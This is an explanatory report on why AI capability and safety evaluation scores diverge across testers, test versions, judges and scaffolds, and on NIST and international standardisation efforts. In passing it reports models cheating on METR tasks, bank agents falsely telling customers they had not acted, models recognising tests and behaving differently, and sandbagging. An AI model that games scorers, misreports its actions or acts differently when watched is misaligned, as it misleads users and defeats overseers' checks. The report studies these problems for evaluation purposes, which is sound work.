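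Each of the three rules measures something different. Counting cheating as failure credits the model only for what it did honestly, but it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the shortcut had not existed. Excluding those attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the model satisfies the scorer. If a regulator is interested in hacking ability, some of the cheating could be evidence of it.

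METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. A better solution would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, because how evaluators treat cheating matters less when less of it succeeds.

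### New versions of the same test

Testers repair faulty tasks, add harder ones and correct their calculations, and each change can alter the score of an unchanged model. In January 2026, METR replaced the first version of its test with *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some of them because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved to the Inspect software, which accounts for only a small part of the changes in scores. The table shows the results for seven models.

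| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Under a rule with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have scored below the threshold in the old version of the test and above it in the new one. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

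On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its calculation. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the correction cut recent time horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. Results from before and after the correction are both called Time Horizon 1.1.

Other defensible ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. A model's horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. METR (2026) had warned in January that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

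Tests also change because models become too good for them. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The host of an Epoch AI podcast puts the useful life of most new benchmarks at a few months. GPQA, the science benchmark, lasted about two years. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 of the time-horizon test as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues that a saturated benchmark is still informative because a high score shows that models can do that kind of task. A regulator can use it to establish that ability, but not to rank the best models.

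Maintainers may then drop the tasks that every model solves. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks and maintainers remove 50 of the 80 it solved, its score falls from 80% to 60%. Others replace the whole benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in one programming language, to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks in four. Scores from before and after such a switch cannot be compared directly.

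### Linking old scores to new ones

If the only change to a test is the removal of faulty items, a simple correction may be enough. For its index of model ability, which combines 59 benchmarks, Epoch AI divides old FrontierMath scores by the highest score the errors allowed. With an error rate of 43%, an old score of 40% becomes 40 / 0.57 = 70%. The correction assumes that models got no credit on faulty problems and that those problems were as hard as the others. If a model has both an old and a new score, Epoch AI uses the new one.

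For larger changes, a tester can run the same models on both versions and compare the results. Among the five newer models in METR's table, time horizons rose by a factor of 1.23 on average (the geometric mean). A threshold of 180 minutes in the old version would correspond to 221 minutes in the new one, and GPT-5, at 214, would be below the threshold again. But GPT-5's own large increase raised that average. Without GPT-5, the factor is 1.16 and the threshold is 208 minutes, which GPT-5 exceeds. Time horizons fell for the two GPT-4 models, so no single factor works for the whole range. A reliable conversion needs many models near the threshold, and any verdict must account for its margin of error.

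Recalculating scores after a test changes also requires access to old models. METR recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models from its first version, partly because some were no longer publicly available. For its long-term trend, it had to combine old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest.

A rule that sets a threshold therefore has to specify the version of the test, and a version number such as 1.1 may not be precise enough. The specification should cover the tasks, the answer key, the treatment of cheating, the calculation and the computing resources. Terminal-Bench already treats computing resources as part of the version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels results by version and links to the raw data and code, so outsiders can recalculate the results. Epoch AI also keeps the old version of FrontierMath available.

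A rule permanently tied to one version of a benchmark would eventually rely on a saturated test whose questions may have leaked, and would preserve any errors in its answer key. If the rule referred to "the current version" instead, the benchmark's maintainers could change who falls under the rule by replacing a few tasks. The regulator could keep that decision for itself and adopt a new version only after enough models had been tested on both the old and new versions.

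## Why safety scores are harder to compare than capability scores

When a programming test marks a correct solution wrong, engineers can find the error and fix the test. A safety test's answer key also includes a judgment about what a model should refuse to do, and competent testers can disagree about that without either having made a mistake.

### What counts as harmful

Besides the attack success rate, testers publish two main kinds of safety score. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A propensity score is the share of staged situations in which the model behaves in an unwanted way without being attacked.

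A high refusal rate is only good if the requests deserve refusal. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, therefore tested agents in a simulated bank and counted both violations, where an agent did something the bank's rules forbid, and over-refusals, where it failed to do something they require. An agent that refused everything would commit no violations but would be useless to customers. Some of the bank's rules are stricter than the EU laws they paraphrase, so an action that counts as a violation may be legal under those laws. Propensity scores require similar decisions, such as whether flattering a user counts as deception.

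*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 prompts that other researchers had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered between 31 and 52% of the prompts without any attack, but this is weak evidence of poor safeguards, because some prompts merely asked for tips on adult dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work. Ten prompts concerned political activities. Under OpenAI's policy, answering would be a clear violation for one of them, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered all ten would fail on 100% of them under the original labels, on 80% if borderline cases count as violations, and on 10% if only the clear violation counts.

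### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Two testers can correctly report different attack success rates for the same model because they make different numbers of attempts per request. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, a tester who makes one attempt per request would publish a rate of 2%. A tester who makes ten, and counts a request as a success if any attempt works, would publish 18% (1 − 0.98^10). With 100 attempts, the rate would be 87%.

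Two models with the same success rate on single attempts can have very different success rates over ten attempts, so a regulator cannot convert one score into the other without knowing how the successes are spread across requests. A single-attempt rate of 2% can arise in different ways. If every request has a 2% chance of success, 18% of requests will succeed at least once in ten attempts. If one request in five has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the figure is 13%. If one request in fifty always succeeds and the rest never do, it is still 2%.

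Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect when they repeated an earlier experiment with two Llama 2 models. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts varied much more. This happened because some settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that otherwise had almost none.

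Published comparisons sometimes set a success rate based on many attempts per request against one based on a single attempt. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the 89% came from the best of 392 answers per request and the 31% from a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. The newer method may still be better, but comparing these two rates does not show that it is.

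They set two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. To check this, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the requests represent, what resources and access the attacker has, and how single attempts combine into one rate. The second, measurement validity, is that the requests represent those goals and the judge applies the definition of success correctly. A larger sample satisfies neither condition, since it only narrows the error bars around 2% and 18%. A tester who didn't log every attempt often can't recalculate the rate later.

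Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a perfect result supports a low harm rate. Suppose a model produces no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely at a true harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is fairly good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Two models with perfect results may therefore have very different rates of rare failures, which may matter most for catastrophic risks.

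### How far judge models agree

Testers check a judge model by comparing its grades with those of people or of another judge, but the simple agreement rate looks too good when unsafe answers are rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judge models graded the same 250 answers and agreed on 95.2% of them. One found 21 unsafe answers and the other 19. But a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with the first judge 91.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

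κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges that flagged 21 and 19 answers at random would agree on 85.3% of the 250, so κ is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The totals also imply that both judges flagged only 14 of the 26 answers flagged by at least one. Switching judges would therefore barely change the unsafe rate, but it would change which answers count as unsafe. Agreement with a human was higher, with a κ of 0.86 on 185 answers, though there was only one human grader. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also recommends measures that correct for chance.

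Even a judge with the same accuracy for two models can make one look safer than the other. The rate it reports is, on average,

reported rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where d is the share of real successes that the judge detects and f is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if d and f are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

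When few attacks succeed, false alarms can make up most of the successes a judge reports. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate is then 2.9%, almost three times the true one. Judges also make different errors on different models. In an earlier study, two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

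A judge can also miss failures because it sees only the conversation. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's bank, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. A judge that read only the messages would have recorded these as correct refusals. Huyut avoided the problem by scoring from a log of the agents' actions.

### How wording changes a verdict

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models judge whether an agent called the right software tools in the right order, a task with known answers. It used 3,808 records, six judge models and five models to be judged. The judges gave each answer 0, half a point or a full point on each of four aspects, and a program calculated the correct scores. On hard tasks without a reference answer, all six judges matched the program to between 77 and 82%, whatever their size. Even when the judges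 saw the correct answer, they agreed with one another only moderately (κ of about 0.42).

Detailed written criteria for each aspect raised a judge's agreement with the grading program by 4.8 to 6.5 points in one pairing of judge and tested model. In a second pairing the effect was smaller, and on hard tasks it reversed. Asking judges to reason step by step changed agreement by at most 0.3 points. To check the program, people graded 120 hard records and agreed with it 92.7% of the time. Judging harm is a different task, so these percentages do not carry over to safety tests, but they suggest that two institutes using the same judge model also need the same written criteria.

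*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that paraphrases and small formatting changes can affect a judge's verdicts, and that no judge configuration was robust throughout. But *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reworded the instructions for a safety judge and found that the scores under the two versions were more than moderately correlated. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 37 models as judges with five prompts and concludes that they are a workable substitute for people in basic quality and security checks. A high correlation suggests that rankings will stay similar, but not that the same number of answers will exceed a threshold. If a new wording adds 0.1 to every harm score, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet more answers can exceed a threshold of 0.5.

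Replacing the judge model with another kind of grader can change a safety score more than rewording the judge's instructions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) fixed his main analysis plan in advance and scored about 60,000 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. He calculated that replacing the judge model with a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 points on a test of social bias and 20 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two formats also used different graders, so these differences can't be attributed to question format alone.

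### Scaffolds affect models differently

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same scaffold changes different models in the same way. The scaffolds were four sets of instructions, one of which told the model to help users check its answers. Two outside coders rated this help from 0 to 2 without knowing which scaffold had produced each answer. The table shows the average ratings for 12 medical, legal and technical questions.

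| Model | Plain chatbot | Scaffold that asks for help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

All 12 of Claude's answers with the special scaffold got the top rating, and a change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's ratings also varied between scaffolds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

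The study has 180 transcripts, but each average in the table comes from only 12, which is too few to show that a scaffold has no effect. If a scaffold improved one answer in ten, a sample of 12 would still show no improvement 28% of the time. The study therefore supports the claim that a scaffold can change one model greatly while any effect on another is much smaller. It does not show that GPT-4o is insensitive to scaffolds, and it does not support estimates for other subjects. It also covered only one aspect of safety, help with checking, and did not test refusals or attacks.

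Huyut's experiment is larger, with 156 cases for each of 20 combinations of four open models and five scaffolds. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, and 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. It ranked first of the four models with the first scaffold and last with the second. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7%. But a direct test of whether scaffolds affect the models differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Huyut interprets the changes in rank as a warning about tests with a single scaffold, not as a precise ordering.

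Scaffolds may matter little on average, but they can change individual models' safety scores substantially and in opposite directions. In Gringras's study, scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet on the sycophancy test, a scaffold that splits a question among several copies of a model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This may be partly because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question, which changed the test as well as the setup.

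Attacks can produce even larger effects. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38 to 60% when the model ran inside one of several scaffolds for scientific work. Other combinations of model and scaffold changed little or became safer. For simpler attacks, the study counts a request as a success if any of three runs succeeds, so readers cannot compare those rates directly with the adaptive attack's.

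### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is meant to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. The prediction fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. It measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

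These measurements also have reproducibility problems. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classified almost none of the records as tests (0 to 5%) when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% when asked about the conversation's origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. Results also depended on which model had produced the real conversations, because all the models judged Claude's to be more lifelike than others, and this effect was large enough to change the ranking.

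A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so testers also count how often a model mentions the possibility in its written reasoning. The rates vary widely. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests. Both results are lower bounds, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic system card from June 2026, awareness in the company's Mythos 5 model was "significant, and not always verbalized".

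Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios about blackmail and other crimes, because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, according to its system card, quoted by the blogger Willison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

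The effect of test awareness on behaviour is less certain. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in that model. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful requests, and other behaviour changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test may help it recognise misuse in any setting. Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behaviour for the later Opus 4.8, but its measures of awareness disagreed. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, while data from the auditing tool Petri showed the opposite trend. The online critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness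 and that its graders, mostly from the same model family, may share the tested model's assumptions.

Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of situations that it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. Its misbehaviour rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% in tests and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1% in real use. Model B misbehaves in 5% of situations of either kind. Every laboratory that runs the test carefully will find A safer than B, but in real use A misbehaves almost twice as often as B. A regulator cannot simply raise the measured rates to correct for this, because Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test if it believes its actions have no consequences.

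Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that sandbags a test of dangerous abilities gets a low score, and if it does so consistently, other testers will reproduce that score. How often models sandbag is hard to measure, because the tester has to know what the model could have done. Li and colleagues had to assume that their models reported honestly whether they recognised a test, an assumption they describe as untested in both their own work and earlier studies.

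### What shared prompts and graders can fix

Much of this disagreement would disappear if everyone tested models with the same prompts, number of attempts, definition of harm and judge. Testers would no longer compare a score from one attempt with a score from ten, or unknowingly apply different policies. Shared safety benchmarks such as AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, are based on this idea.

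This reply is strong where models differ a lot. In *ActBench* (2026), a test of office agents, changing the model affected attack success rates more than changing the scaffold. The rates of two models whose runs were equally long differed by 69.4 percentage points. Ordinary judge errors are unlikely to reverse such a gap. A regulator who wants to find the weakest models in a group could learn a good deal from a fixed protocol.

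Even when models are tested with the same judge and setup, smaller gaps between their scores are harder to interpret. The judge may make more mistakes with one model than with another, and the setup may suit some models better. If a regulator combines several benchmarks into one safety score, the comparison also depends on which benchmarks it chooses. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a composite at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and concluded that it should not decide whether a model is released. A fixed protocol also doesn't prevent contamination or stop models from recognising its prompts.

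Vishwarupe and colleagues object that current practice often puts comparability ahead of validity. They would still use fixed scaffolds, but several of them, and report each result with the configuration that produced it. A regulator could then see whether a model's lead depends on the setup, but the evaluation would require more runs and produce a table of results instead of one number.

The definition of harm remains a political choice even if every laboratory applies it identically. A government that rejects a consortium's definition may be able to regrade the model's stored answers under its own rules instead of repeating the whole test. This works only if the tester shares the answers as well as the score, and if the prompts cover what the government considers harmful.

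## Attempts to standardise testing and reporting

Testers often get different scores because they make different but defensible choices where no rule exists. NIST, the Network and several groups of researchers have begun to write rules for these choices. Almost everything they have produced is a draft or voluntary guidance, and it leaves testers to make many of the choices that most affect scores.

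### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

CAISI, the institute within NIST, published its draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

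AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance that NIST wrote mainly for technical staff who test models. The draft covers automatically graded benchmarks, and its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A separate report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models. The Network's own guidance, published in July 2026, still linked to the January draft of AI 800-2, so NIST had probably not issued a final version by then.

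Much of the NIST AI 800-2 draft lists things for testers to consider and document. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft presents the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also states that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt's format or the test environment. One tester could therefore run each item once with a plain prompt while another ran it ten times with a carefully tuned one, and both could claim to have followed the draft if they explained what they did.

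The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on how many tasks a model solves. They want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective with four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much damage its failures do.

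Suppose two agents each have an average score of 70% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks, and the second has a 70% chance of solving each of the 100. Over five runs, the first agent solves 70 tasks every time, while the second would be expected to solve only about 17 tasks in all five (100 × 0.7⁵). A company could avoid the first agent's failures by not assigning it the 30 tasks it fails, but it could not avoid the second agent's failures this way.

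Researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that errors in an answer key distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, nearly every agent's predictability improved once the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors.

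One proposal would require testers to run every task several times and to vary the instructions and conditions. The study behind it used five runs per task. Repeating and varying the runs would reveal much of the variation that a single run cannot show, but it would be expensive. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, would have cost between about $85,000 and $250,000.

The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks for guidance on tests used as a basis for certification, because regulators, certifiers and insurers increasingly rely on the results. Besides a well-run test, a certifier needs a pass mark and a rule for borderline cases.

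### The Network's guidance

The Network completed its first best-practice document around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. The document is for independent evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing tests instead of writing their own. Like NIST's draft, it has no legal force.

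The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is stricter about grading than about prompts and settings. But it defines comparability as comparison across models, versions or points in time, and does not mention testers. Two institutes could therefore use different judge models and both comply, as long as each graded every model in the same way.

Shared grading would also remove only some of the differences in the Network's own pilot. Singapore's first score in mathematics was low because of how answers were extracted and because of the token limit. Extraction is part of grading, but the token limit is a setting, which testers would still choose themselves. On the reading test, the guidance would accept the prompts of all three institutes, so the gap between their scores would remain.

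The guidance is more specific about records. Testers should keep complete logs of the tested model and the judge model, and record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. They should also give each version of a test a three-part number. The first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is fixed. METR left its version number at 1.1 after a correction in March 2026. Under this scheme, the correction would have changed the number from 1.1.0 to 1.1.1.

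The document does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or the interpretation of results. These omissions include many of the tests that matter most to a regulator worried about misuse. Many of the document's recommendations apply to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for advice on scaffolds and isolated test environments. NIST has started to fill one of the gaps with a draft about measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. It asked for comments on the draft on 24 November 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

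The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus from the Network members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Evaluators should, for example, define their objective beforehand, estimate uncertainty, check for significant problems even when money is short, and consider different languages and cultures. None of the points sets a number of runs, a token budget or a benchmark. The participants agreed that templates for test reports can be useful, but not on how flexible the templates should be.

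### Custom tests and a common test

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, a draft that was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. They put a system through a set of "events" and "tools", which produce data on the concepts they want to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

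A hospital and a bank could both follow the method fully and produce entirely different tests, so a regulator could not compare their scores. The tests differ by design, because a hospital needs to know whether a system works for its own patients.

NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST gives them all the same test, using the same criteria and data that developers have not seen. The first tests are for models that process images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST will test leading models on them in return. The programme starts with a few models and will expand in four phases (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

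AITE standardises more than the other efforts because NIST controls the items, the scoring and the run. Using a single tester removes the differences between laboratories, but it also prevents anyone from measuring how large they would have been. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance in other uses, and that publishing a result does not amount to approval.

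The renamed institute is also helping to create new benchmarks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The institute developed DualChem with the company Scale AI, which tested about 30 models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best models. Most models answered questions even when they identified the potential for misuse. Scale AI withholds the questions to prevent developers from training on them, so other laboratories need its cooperation to repeat the test.

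### International and European standards

In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published ISO/IEC TS 4213, which specifies how to measure the performance of models that sort items into categories, such as spam filters. In 2025 they added ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems. Other parts of the 42119 series, including one on deliberate attacks by testers, were still drafts at the end of that year. The published specifications describe methods but do not prescribe a common set of questions for language models.

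NIST hopes to influence standardisation with "zero drafts", its term for texts that standards bodies can develop further. In 2025, it published an outline of one on AI testing and invited comments. The draft is meant to help people choose suitable tests for a particular system and to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards.

International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, though it may comply in another way.

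The draft standard prEN 18286 was the first of these texts to reach public consultation, in October 2025. It covers quality management, or how a company organises and checks its work, and does not explain how to calculate a comparable score. The standards are for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice.

### Making differences visible

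Other projects let testers keep their own methods but ask them to describe those methods in a common form. This can help readers see why two scores differ, though it does not make the scores agree. For example, one model, LLaMA 65B, had published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on the same test of general knowledge. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, it took a lengthy investigation to find that the testers had used different evaluation software.

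Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common file format for evaluation results and have set up a public database that uses it. Each record has fields for the tester, the model, the service that ran it, the settings and how the score works, and can also include every answer the model gave. Testers may leave fields blank, since a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. Nobody can overwrite a record once the database has accepted it, and conflicting results remain side by side.

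By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. The table shows how often records include certain details, averaged across the formats.

| Detail | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Type of score | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that served the model | 27% |
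| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the output | 23% |

These averages weight each format equally, however many results it contributed. Of all the results, 98% do not identify the platform, although the choice of provider can change a model's score.

Even the name of a score can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower values are better:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

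Perplexity is calculated from a model's total prediction error over a text divided by the number of units in the text, which some testers count in tokens and others in words. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.5 per token and 8.8 per word, while OPT-6.7B has 10.9 per token and 12.3 per word. OPT's perplexity is therefore about twice Llama's per token but only 40% higher per word, because the two models divide words into tokens differently.

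Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check old results. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests, and compared their scores with the official ones item by item. IBM Research, which helps lead the project, says the results mostly matched. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores agreed, and the researchers attribute the differences to chance.

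Two larger discrepancies had other causes. On one benchmark, a model called Pythia had scored zero because the official records contained empty answers from it. In the rerun, it produced answers and got a low score above zero. On another benchmark, the rerun used the same instructions but selected entirely different items, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. Comparing only the average scores would not have revealed that they came from different questions. The researchers could trace this problem, but they caution that the format cannot always reveal why scores differ when details about how a model ran are missing.

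*Evaluation Cards*, the proposed reporting format, summarises records from the same database for researchers and policymakers. Its developers reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators and policy staff to decide what a report should contain. They then applied the format to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models.

In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one item from a short list of details that a second tester would need. For ordinary tests, the list contains only the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, it adds the scaffold, the test plan and the limits on the run. Every record of an agent test lacked the test plan and the run limits. The list does not include hardware, although a memory limit can change an agent's score, so a record can meet this standard and still lack details needed to repeat the test exactly.

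Developers' records were the least complete. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing details may be in developers' technical reports, since many of the database's results come from leaderboards and automatic conversion, but a regulator would have to look for them by hand.

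Only 1.8% of the combinations of model and benchmark in the database had results from more than one party, so the rest could not be checked for disagreement. Where several organisations had reported the same kind of score, their results differed by more than the format's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. This rate does not apply to scores in general, because the 181 cases are a small and possibly unusual group, and the threshold does not account for chance.

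The format shows what information is missing but assigns no grade for it. This helps a careful reader, but gives a developer little reason to supply the information unless customers or regulators ask for it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for the Network's series on good practice, proposes that every test report explain, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes that evaluators consider withholding dangerous test material, successful attack methods, and test items that developers could use for training.

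ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for different readers. The public would learn how evaluators built and checked a secret test, and perhaps see artificial examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more sensitive details, and the developer a full account of the weaknesses found. A foreign institute might then be able to repeat a test of knowledge about weapons even though the public could not. ISED offers principles rather than a fixed reporting format, so two evaluators could still describe similar tests in ways that are hard to compare.

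### How other laboratories make results comparable

In fields such as water testing, a laboratory's report describes its method, and independent checks show whether the laboratory can carry it out correctly.

Laboratories can check their measurements with *reference materials*, samples with a known value and a stated margin of error. A laboratory that measures lead in water can test a sample known to contain 10 micrograms per litre. If it gets 14, it knows that something is wrong before it tests drinking water.

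*Interlaboratory tests* send identical samples to many laboratories. If they all follow one prescribed method, the spread of their results indicates how reproducible the method is. In a proficiency test, by contrast, each laboratory usually works as it normally does, and the organiser assesses the laboratory. A common measure is

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / accepted standard deviation

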